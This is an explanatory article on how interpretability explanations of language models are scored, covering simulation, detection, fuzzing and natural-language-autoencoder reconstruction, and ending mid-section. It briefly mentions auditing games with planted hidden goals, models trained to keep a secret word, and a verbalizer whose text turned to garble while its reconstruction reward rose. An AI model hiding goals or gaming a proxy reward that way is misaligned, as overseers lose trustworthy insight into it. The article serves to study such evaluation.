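# Does reconstruction fidelity measure whether an explanation helps a human?

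## What is explained, to whom, and what counts as help

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. In a growing share of this work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, one model receives a piece of another model's internal state and writes a short description of it in plain English. Nobody can check millions of these descriptions by hand, so researchers score them automatically. One common score, reconstruction fidelity, measures how closely a second network can rebuild the internal state from the description alone. The people who read the descriptions usually want to know something else, such as why a model refused a request or whether it has an unstated goal.

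### Activations, neurons and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds an activation for each token, which is a list of typically several thousand unlabeled numbers. Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back to it, so activations in later layers combine information from the preceding text with predictions about the words to come.

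A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and it outputs one number. A model has a fixed number of neurons, which makes them seem natural to explain, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises a common account of why, in which a model has to represent more features than its list of numbers has places, so the features share space and any one neuron contributes to many of them.

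The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull the overlapping features apart. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after converting it into an internal code. In an SAE the code has room for a very large number of entries, but a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. The result rewrites an activation h as a short sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

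Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a learned direction in activation space, called a feature, and each a is how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards a small error between h and the sum, and few active terms. It does not reward readability, as Šekrst and Geld point out, so a person or a model labels the features afterwards by looking at the texts in which each one is strongest and naming what those texts have in common. An SAE can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses a language model to name them.

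Neurons and features are both components, which are parts of a model that can be on to varying degrees. Many papers use "activation" for the output of one neuron as well as for the whole list. It is less confusing to say that a component fires and to keep "activation" for the list.

### Explaining a component and explaining one activation

An explanation of a component is a general claim about what makes it fire across many texts. In OpenAI's large early effort, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. These descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire, not how its firing affects the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron described as firing on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. Testing a neuron's effect on the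 output requires intervening in the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes such a test for a neuron that supposedly tracks years. The model receives "The year after Y is" and reliably answers Y + 1. The experimenter then replaces the neuron's value with the value it takes on a different input and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

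An explanation of an activation concerns one position in one text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the activation at the line break. They then used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models trained together to describe an activation in English and reconstruct it from that description. The NLA described a humorous verse that would probably end on "rabbit", a word Claude had not yet written.

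Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished global interpretability, which concerns general patterns, from local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for a specific decision. This older distinction only roughly matches the one between component and activation explanations. A component explanation is global in that it applies across texts, but it describes only a tiny part of the model. An activation explanation applies to a single moment, but it is meant to cover everything the model holds at that layer.

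People also use component explanations to read single activations. An SAE can list the strongest features at a given token, each with its label; Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, supplied the top 15 per position. Whoever receives the list has to combine the labels into an account of this text, although somebody wrote them while looking at other texts. A label that is right in general can still mislead in a particular case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see an advantage in NLAs because their output doesn't have to be assembled in this way.

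### Four scores and who consumes the explanation

A simulation score applies to explanations of components. A language model receives the explanation and some text and predicts how strongly the component fires on each token, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real firing. Round-trip reconstruction applies to explanations of activations, which are lists of numbers. The explanation goes to a reconstructor, a network trained to turn it back into an estimate of the original numbers. In a prediction task, a person or a model uses the explanation to forecast what the explained model will do, such as whether a given change to the prompt would change its answer. In a fault-finding task, an investigator uses the explanation to find a defect or a hidden goal. In tests called auditing games, researchers have planted that defect or goal.

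Only the prediction and fault-finding tasks involve a reader who has something to do. The simulating model and the reconstructor only recover the data that the explanation came from. That is a good engineering target, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement for a general audience, says openly that an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But a reconstructor can work from text that no person would accept. In early runs without a preliminary round of training on ordinary summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes saw the explanations turn into garble while the reconstruction score went up.

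Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms *to a human*. They sorted evaluations by how much they involve people. In the most demanding evaluations, experts use the explanation in their real work. Less demanding experiments give lay people simplified tasks, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input. The least demanding evaluations use formal proxies without people, such as simulation and reconstruction scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated that kind of model. With NLAs, the proxy came first because it is what training optimises.

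### Informative, true, useful

Much of the disagreement about these scores comes from running together three properties of an explanation.

An explanation is informative if something about this particular activation can be recovered from it. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If an explanation mentions only the lending of a book, a judge cannot tell which sentence it came from. An explanation that also identifies the lender is informative about the instance. Their score compares the probability the judge assigns to the right answer when it sees the matching explanation with the probability it assigns when it sees the explanation of the other, similar sentence. They call this score "utility", but the name fits poorly because the judge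 never sees the source text. The score therefore measures what the explanation contains and cannot show whether someone who already had the text would gain anything from it.

An explanation is true if its claims hold. Claims about the source text are easy to check against the text, but claims about what the model is doing are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld imagine explaining a state as one that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the state. That the model is deciding something is a claim about the state's role, and only an experiment on the model could confirm or refute it, however plausible it sounds.

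An explanation is useful if a reader does better with it than without it. The size of the difference is the uplift:

uplift = (reader's performance with the explanation) − (same reader's performance without it)

An invented case shows how the three come apart. A customer writes to a shop's assistant, which is a language model, about a vase that reached her cracked. Her brother bought it in Lisbon as a present for her. The assistant refuses a refund, and it would have granted one if she had bought the vase herself. A reader has the whole exchange and must predict whether the answer would change if the vase had not been a present. A tool supplies this explanation of the activation just before the assistant's reply:

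> A broken teapot from Porto. The message is in English. Look again at who paid.

The opening claim is false, because the message mentions neither a teapot nor Porto. But one can still infer from it that the message concerns damage to a fragile household object with some link to Portugal. A reconstructor trained on thousands of similar, nearly correct claims could use that information to produce an activation close to the real one. The claim doesn't help the reader, who can already see the message on the screen.

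The explanation "the message is in English" is true, but if all of the shop's customers write in English, it is worthless because it fits every activation equally well. It also cannot raise the reconstruction score, because always guessing the average activation scores zero.

"Look again at who paid" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false. If the tool ends every explanation with this line, whatever the activation, the line contains no information about the activation being explained. It can still be useful, because a reader who follows the advice may notice the brother and make the right prediction.

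The teapot example has real counterparts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sorts claims by whether they are true and whether the reconstruction depends on them, and one of its four categories is false claims that the reconstruction needs. The example of all-purpose advice matters for experimental design because a reader can improve for reasons unrelated to the activation. One way to control for this is to shuffle the explanations and measure how much of the benefit remains. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, scores every reader by how much it improves on its own performance with shuffled evidence.

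A false explanation can also be useful. If the tool had produced "the shop's rules forbid refunds on presents" when the shop has no such rule, the reader would have predicted correctly for the wrong reason, and would probably have answered the next question about the rules incorrectly. Uplift is always specific to a particular reader and task.

Whether an explanation helps also depends heavily on what the reader already has without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a model could recover known facts from NLA explanations, and they note that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all of those tests. The tests can therefore compare one NLA with another but cannot show that anybody needs an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues address this by comparing each tool with a predictor that sees only the transcript. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with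 Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly subtracts accuracy without the explanation from accuracy with it. The difference can be negative, since a fluent but mistaken explanation can lead a reader to abandon a correct answer. An average near zero can also result from gains and losses that cancel, as Karvonen and colleagues found when they looked at individual cases.

### Does a higher score mean more help?

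The question can now be put exactly: does a higher reconstruction score imply, or at least predict, more uplift for a person?

The strict version of the implication fails, even for a perfect reconstruction score. Denamganaï gives a general way to construct counterexamples. A consistent relabelling changes the words in every explanation but keeps different texts different, and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling before reconstructing. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the words in their ordinary sense now takes away different claims, some of them false.

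Whether better reconstruction predicts more useful explanations may depend on what is being compared. Within the training of a single natural language autoencoder (NLA), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more facts could be recovered from explanations as reconstruction improved. Across their three Claude models, however, the NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction score throughout and did best on four of the five tests, although differences between the underlying models make that comparison hard to interpret. The relation can also fail within one training run. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked a set of tests, several of them modelled on auditing work, over 500 training iterations. Every test improved in the first 100 iterations, but some then declined while reconstruction kept improving. Someone choosing between a half-trained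 tool and a fully trained one on reconstruction alone could therefore pick the one less suited to the job.

None of those tests measured uplift for a person. The judge in the study by Lek and colleagues is the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main predictor in the study by Karvonen and colleagues is Claude Opus 4.8, and the auditor that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues equipped with an NLA is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Researchers use models mostly because studies with people are hard to scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes this difficulty in recounting how the field moved from controlled studies with people to language models as readers. Some small studies with people still appear. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 volunteers, all students from bachelor's to doctoral level and most of them frequent users of language models.

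*ConSim* (2025) calls the stand-ins "user-LLMs" and presents them as an approximation that can motivate later studies with people. It cites earlier work in which studies with models and studies with people tended to reach similar conclusions. That is some reassurance, though agreement on other sorts of explanation may not carry over to NLA output. A language model can also bypass the explanation altogether, the problem named in the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Nor does it tire. An NLA produces around 500 tokens for each activation, and an agent can search or summarise thousands of these descriptions, while a person might read a few dozen in a morning. Testing with a model could therefore understate or overstate how much an explanation helps a person. A strong model may gain nothing from an explanation because it had already inferred the content from the transcript,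 when a person would have missed it. It may also find a weak signal in a mass of repetitive text that a person would have stopped reading.

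## Simulation scores: predicting when a component fires

In 2023, OpenAI graded each of its GPT-2 neuron descriptions by testing how well a language model could use it to predict when the neuron would fire. Most later scores for component explanations copy or simplify this method.

### From explanation to score

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of notes for a university class, describes the steps. The OpenAI researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 in which a given neuron fired most strongly. They showed GPT-4 these texts, with the neuron's activity on each token, and asked for a short explanation. A second GPT-4, the simulator, then predicted the neuron's activity on each token from the explanation alone. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and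 near 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron's explanation is "words for damage", the test text is "The vase arrived cracked on Friday", and each word counts as one token. The numbers are invented.

| Token | The | vase | arrived | cracked | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 2. Subtracting it leaves −2, 1, −2, 7, −2, −2 for the real activity and −2, −2, 0, 8, −2, −2 for the prediction. The correlation is the sum of the products of these pairs, divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

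r = 66 / √(66 × 80) ≈ 0.91

The score is high even though the simulator missed the firing on "vase" and wrongly predicted some on "arrived", because the correct peak on "cracked" outweighs both mistakes. Halving all of the simulator's numbers would not change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Putting the peak on the wrong token lowers the score far more. If the simulator had given the 10 to "arrived" and the 2 to "cracked", the score would have been −0.08, even though it would still have correctly predicted firing somewhere in this sentence.

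In practice, scoring pools tokens from several texts, and the choice of texts matters as much as the formula. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any firing to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a "top-and-random" mix, which combines the texts where the neuron fires most strongly with random ones. This mix favours the explanation because GPT-4 wrote it from texts where the neuron fired strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its explanations on random texts alone. The scores fell significantly, though SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

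Even on the favourable mix, the average score in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL was only 0.147. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The researchers also repeatedly adjusted a direction in layer 10 so that its activity better matched the activity predicted from its explanation. Atkinson and Feucht report that directions found this way averaged 0.718. So a low score can mean that the explanation is poor, or that the component has no short explanation.

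Correlation cannot show whether the simulator's errors matter to the model. For that, OpenAI's researchers defined an ablation score. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the simulated activity while the model ran, measured how far its next-token predictions moved, and compared this with the effect of holding the neuron at its average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activity) / (change with average activity)

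A score of 1 means the model's output stays the same, and 0 means the simulation does no better than the average. The test takes a lot of compute, and the researchers mostly used correlation after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

### Scores and human judgement

A high simulation score could in principle come from an explanation that another copy of GPT-4 can use but a person cannot. OpenAI hired contractors to write and rate explanations. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the raters preferred explanations with higher scores, which counts against that worry. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

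*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, indicates how large that gap is for SAE features. On 100 features, human-written explanations had a median simulation score of 0.36, against 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.29 for those of the open model Llama 3.1 70B. On fuzzing, a score that takes less compute and counts right and wrong judgements about marked tokens, the human explanations had a median of 0.75 and the two models' had 0.75 and 0.76. Perhaps the human explanations were better only at predicting how strongly each token activates a feature, which fuzzing does not test, but 100 features are too few to be sure.

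Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well an explanation fitted a text in which the feature fired. The ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 texts. They had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing score and 0.60 with the simulation score, which is decent agreement for automatic scores. But the raters had the text in front of them and judged only the fit. They didn't have to use the explanation to predict or find out anything, so the ratings measure how plausible people find an explanation and don't show whether it provides uplift.

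### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring is slow because the simulator must produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced the numbers with yes-or-no judgements. They reasoned that an SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so knowing whether it fires accounts for most of its variation.

In detection, a language model receives the explanation and a handful of short texts, and decides for each text whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. For the sentence about the cracked vase, the right answer in detection is yes. In fuzzing, the model should accept a copy with "cracked" marked and reject one with "Friday" marked. An explanation that suggested "arrived" might pass detection, but it would do badly in fuzzing. Both tests use equal numbers of positive and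 negative examples, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

Both methods cost at least five times less than the fastest form of simulation and around 30 times less than simulating one token at a time. In a blog post on the project, EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 at $1,300, compared with the roughly $200,000 that earlier methods would have cost.

Fuzzing and detection both take less compute than simulation, but fuzzing scores track simulation scores more closely. Over 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Scores for a single explanation can still differ widely. For example, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Telling a marked link from a marked non-link is easy, whereas the simulator had to work out which parts of the link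 activated the feature. Another explanation, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked verbs were easy to recognise, but 0.43 on detection because nearly any English sentence contains such a verb. Paulo and colleagues advise using more than one score for this reason.

Their paper also gives two cases showing that the best way to sample texts for the explainer depends on the feature. From the texts that activated one feature most strongly, the explainer concluded that it fired on the idea of a buffer, something that separates or shields. A sample from the whole range of activity added "buff" and the television heroine Buffy, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, the strongest texts led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about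 prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57.

Negative examples are a weak point of detection. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text where a feature doesn't fire is usually unrelated to it. If a feature fires on the word "bank" only when it means the side of a river, the explanation "the word 'bank'" is wrong, but it would score almost perfectly because random negative texts rarely mention banks of any sort. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking negatives from texts that activate similar features, which would make the test harder.

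Detection and fuzzing have still become the usual choice. *Group-SAE* (2024) used both on 64 features per autoencoder, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote and scored the explanations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reported median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. It also found that the explanations mostly reflected the strongest examples, which came from one or a few languages, and missed weaker firing in other languages. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) used a detection-type score to compare a model that lets few neurons fire at once with ordinary dense models. It tested 100 neurons on 20 texts each, ten in which the neuron fired and ten in which it didn't. The sparse model scored 0.866, and a dense model of equal quality scored 0.605.

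*Sparse Transformer* describes its score as closely aligned with human assessments, citing Paulo and colleagues among others. But Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.59 between detection scores and human ratings, so "closely" overstates the agreement. The gap between 0.866 and 0.605 still shows that descriptions of the sparse model's neurons predict their firing much better.

Human checks over a full range of inputs are still rare because they are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studies neurons in image models, estimates that having three people label 50,000 images for a single neuron and explanation costs about $600. Doing this for a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million.

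### Errors in high-scoring explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested 300 of OpenAI's best explanations, sampled from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, on texts chosen to expose mistakes. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the explanation.

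The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that matched their explanations, and only 50% of the examples on which they fired were matches. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a Wednesday music class and in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping.

Huang and colleagues show with a calculation how such an explanation can score so well. OpenAI's score used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest firing and five random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", half of what the explanation covers is wrong. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the mistake never comes up and the explanation can get a perfect score. An explanation can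 also leave out a neuron's rare or weak firing on unrelated words without lowering its score, unless the sample happens to contain that firing.

The test by Huang and colleagues is stricter than OpenAI's in that it counts any activity above zero as firing. A faint response therefore counts as much as a strong one, whereas it barely affects a correlation. Some of the missing 50% may be faint activity that few users would care about. They also report a correlation of −0.1 between their accuracy measure and the simulation score, but all 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and one would expect a weak relation within such a narrow range. The result shows that the score cannot rank the best explanations, not that it fails to separate good ones from bad ones. The random control is reassuring on that second point, because explanations paired with the wrong neurons had an accuracy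 of zero on the same measure, against 0.56 for the real pairs.

The results on causal effect are worse for OpenAI's explanations. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb or naming a country's capital. They ranked neurons by how well the relevant explanation scored, then swapped the values of the top-ranked ones, as in their test with "The year after Y is". On most tasks this worked about as well as swapping the values of random neurons, though the explained neurons did somewhat better on numbers. Swapping neurons chosen because they fired on the relevant words and not on others had a much larger effect. So the layers contained neurons that mattered to the task and could be identified by their activity, but the scored explanations were a poor guide to them. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer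 in any task.

This need not contradict OpenAI's finding that correlation tracks the ablation score. The ablation score measures how well simulated activity reproduces a neuron's effect, whatever that effect is. Huang and colleagues tested whether the neuron's effect is to carry the concept named in the explanation.

### Causes of firing and effects of firing

Neurons' poor causal results might come from using neurons as the unit, since many respond to several things at once. But Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found a similar split with SAE features. They compared descriptions written from the texts that most activate a feature with descriptions written from its effect on the output. They measured that effect with two methods that need little compute. One finds which words the feature's direction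 makes more likely when it is passed directly through the model's final layer. The other amplifies the feature and records which words' scores rise or fall the most.

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature was more active on average for the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

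Descriptions from activating texts generally scored higher than output-based descriptions on the input test and lower on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, they passed the input test 86% of the time, against 71% and 74% for the two output-based methods. For one group of SAE features in Google's Gemma 2, they passed the output test 49% of the time, against 57% and 55%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy, but the pattern held across all the models and feature types they tried.

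They also included descriptions from Transluce, a group that generates several candidates per neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. These did best on the input test, at 90%, but still scored below the output-based descriptions on the output test, so selecting more strongly for simulation score did not close the gap. Giving the explainer both input and output evidence usually improved results on both tests.

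Gur-Arieh and colleagues read 100 pairs of descriptions by hand and judged 41% to be similar and 13% to have no clear relation. In the rest, the two descriptions completed each other or one was a more general version of the other. One feature fired on sentences about business competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Its role is clear only from both descriptions together. It promotes the idea of war in commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A person who had only the first description would expect amplifying the feature to produce more text about business.

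Paulo and colleagues found the same thing with a different measure. They scored how easily a feature's effect on the output could be put into words, and this score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. In their example, a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it, and its detection score is a mediocre 0.6. Discarding low-scoring features would remove this one, although its effect is easy to state.

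### Similar scores for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores depend on the model having learned anything. They compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to untrained versions. Some untrained versions had their weights replaced with random numbers of the same overall size, and others were the original models before training. They trained SAEs on the activations of every version, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations and do the fuzzing test. As a control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each word's usual input, so the same word had a different input each time.

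In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs' reconstruction measures, such as how much of the activation's variance they explained, were also often similar between the two versions. The gap was clearer in small models, which fits earlier work where the scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

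A random network can score well because it still treats the same word the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find features that fire on one particular word, which are very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. Features from randomised models mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained model, activity spread across more tokens in later layers, as expected if those features represent more abstract things. The average fuzzing score did not reflect this difference.

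The explanations of the random models' features are correct. If a feature fires on the word "Friday", anyone with the explanation can predict when it will fire. But a high average score does not prove that the SAE has found something the model *learned* to compute. Heap and colleagues add that SAEs may well capture such things in trained models.

Randomising the SAE does lower the score. When Paulo and colleagues used an SAE with random weights, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, close to the 0.51 for random explanations and well below the 0.76 for a trained SAE. So the score can be used to detect a useless autoencoder, but it may not reveal that the language model underneath is useless. Researchers who report an average score should also report it for a randomised copy of the language model.

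### Putting predicted activity back into the model

If descriptions captured features completely, a language model could use them to predict feature activity, replacing the part of the SAE that computes it. The rest of the SAE would turn the predicted values back into an activation, and the explained model would perform as before. EleutherAI tried this on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE of 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active at any token. In preliminary runs, full replacement almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

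To find out why, the researchers split the job into parts. They showed Llama 3.1 8B a 32-token text and a feature's description, and asked whether the feature was active on the last token. They did this for all the active features in each text and 1,000 random inactive ones. The model recognised 42% of the active features when the descriptions came from texts across the whole range of activity, and 34% when they came only from the texts that activated the feature most strongly. The larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 44%. A current model might do better than these older ones, but the small gain from a much larger model suggests that the descriptions lack much of the needed information.

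Missing half of the active features would be tolerable if the missing ones were weak. Using the true values of only the strongest 20% kept the model's output about as close to the original as using the full SAE did, to within an order of magnitude. When some of the strongest features were missing, the output was badly wrong.

False alarms were a bigger problem. The predicting model correctly dismissed about 90% of inactive features, but with 131,000 features, the other 10% meant about 13,000 were switched on by mistake, compared with 50 that should have been on. EleutherAI estimates that the method would need to correctly dismiss at least 99.9% of inactive features. Counting only high-confidence predictions did not solve the problem. The model predicted with more than 99.9% confidence that about 170 features were active, and that group included a truly active feature only 1% of the time.

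Detection and fuzzing scores don't show this, because they use as many positive examples as negative ones. Accuracy can be 76% on a balanced test even if almost every "yes" would be wrong when the component fires on only one in several thousand examples.

Activation strength was even harder to predict. For features already known to be active, the correlation between predicted and real strength was between 0.16 and 0.21. This test includes only cases where the feature fires, so unlike the usual simulation score, it gives no credit for correctly predicting zeros.

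The experiment also produced some evidence in favour of fuzzing and detection scores. Features with higher scores were easier to classify correctly as active or inactive. When the researchers showed the predicting model each description's fuzzing score as well as the description, it recognised 58% of the active features, up from 42%. These scores are evidence of how far to trust a description when predicting activity on texts like those in the sample, so a tool that shows people descriptions could sensibly show the scores too.

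Someone who wants to know why the shop's assistant refused a refund for the cracked vase may see fifty active features, each with a label that scores 0.9. The scores are some evidence that the labels fit the texts that activate the features. They do not show which features influenced the refusal, or whether reading the labels helps more than reading the customer's message. Finding that out requires a reader with a question to answer, as in experiments that give feature labels to a model that makes predictions or give SAEs to auditors.

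## Round-trip reconstruction: from activation to text and back

Unlike a list of feature labels, an explanation from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is written for one particular activation. Nobody knows what the activation encodes, so the explanation can't be checked against a correct answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead convert the explanation back into an activation and score it by how closely the result matches the original.

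Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, proposed such a system in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. In March 2026, two months before Anthropic published its paper, Slava Chalnev described Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which also pair a model that describes activations with one that rebuilds them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of Chalnev's work while preparing their paper, which applies the method to much larger models.

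### Into English and back

According to Anthropic's announcement, the method starts with three copies of the language model under study. One copy stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second becomes the verbalizer, which turns an activation into an explanation, and the third becomes the reconstructor, which turns the explanation back into an activation.

A language model normally starts by looking up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called the token's embedding. An activation has the same number of entries, so it can take the place of an embedding. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector in four or five short snippets. The prompt contains a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The researchers scale the activation to length 1, multiply it by a constant and substitute it for the placeholder's embedding. The verbalizer then generates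 text as usual.

In the NLAs the researchers released for open models, the constant makes the activation much larger than a typical embedding. They suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches the later layers, whose weights are suited to it. They have not studied this closely, but they found that the verbalizer is sensitive to the choice of constant.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It receives the explanation inside a short prompt that presents it as a summary of some text, and it computes its own activation, r, at the last token of that prompt. An affine map then multiplies r by a learned matrix W and adds a learned list of numbers b:

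ĥ = Wr + b

The result, ĥ, is the estimate of the original activation h. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is necessary because the reconstructor's r is the state of a model that has just processed a description, whereas h is the state of a model in the middle of the original text. These states lie in different regions of the same space, and the map goes from the first region to the second.

For the three Claude models in the main tests, the activations came from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so the explanation and its score cover only that layer. Bazzani and Mossing tested an NLA trained on layer 24 of the open model Qwen3 8B, using versions of the model that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, the NLA revealed the secret more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. The reconstruction score for layer 24 does not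 indicate that the better evidence is in another layer.

### The warm start

Copies of the model can't do either job without further training. The verbalizer has never been given a late-layer activation in place of an embedding, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, a round of ordinary supervised training. They cut snippets of text at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

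Claude never saw the activations, so these summaries are educated guesses about what they contain. Claude was prompted to list the four or five features of the text that would most help a language model predict the next words, ending with a description of the final token. One snippet, about the arrest of a Korean official in 1519, broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary mentioned the formal style of a historical chronicle, the shift to a cabinet meeting the next day, and the need to finish the title.

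The researchers admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, since ordinary text has no assistant whose thoughts Claude might imagine, but they did not study the biases carefully. The summaries are short paragraphs with topic headings, and the verbalizers still write that way at the end of training.

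### The reward and the penalty

After the warm start, the researchers train both models on the round trip, using activations from a large body of text. The reconstructor learns by standard regression. It receives an explanation, and each training step adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ.

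The verbalizer needs another method because its output is a series of separate word choices, so the error cannot flow back through the text to its weights. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling explanations and making the more successful ones more likely. The reward is the negative of the squared error:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training compares them with each other. Suppose it writes three for the customer with the cracked vase, and the squared errors are 0.1 for "a broken teapot from Porto", 0.2 for "a customer wants a refund" and 0.3 for "a letter about furniture". The reward is the negative of the squared error, so the average reward is −0.2, and training makes the teapot explanation more likely and the furniture explanation less likely. Training never compares the explanations with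 the customer's message. Bazzani and Mossing used 256 activations in each training iteration and eight explanations for each activation.

The verbalizer also pays a penalty for drifting away from the style of the warm start. According to Šekrst and Geld, the penalty compares the probabilities that the verbalizer now gives to possible next tokens with those it gave after the warm start. Its measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities over the text that the verbalizer now produces. Training then maximises

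reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing set it to 0.01.

The penalty strongly discourages gibberish but does little to discourage a plausible word that happens to be wrong. If a garbled token had a probability of 0.001 after the warm start and now has 0.5, it adds ln(0.5/0.001) ≈ 6.2 to the penalty whenever the verbalizer uses it. If "teapot" had a probability of 0.1 and now has 0.2, it adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.7.

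### Fraction of variance explained

A squared error is hard to interpret on its own. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares it with the error of a reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always returns the average activation, h̄:

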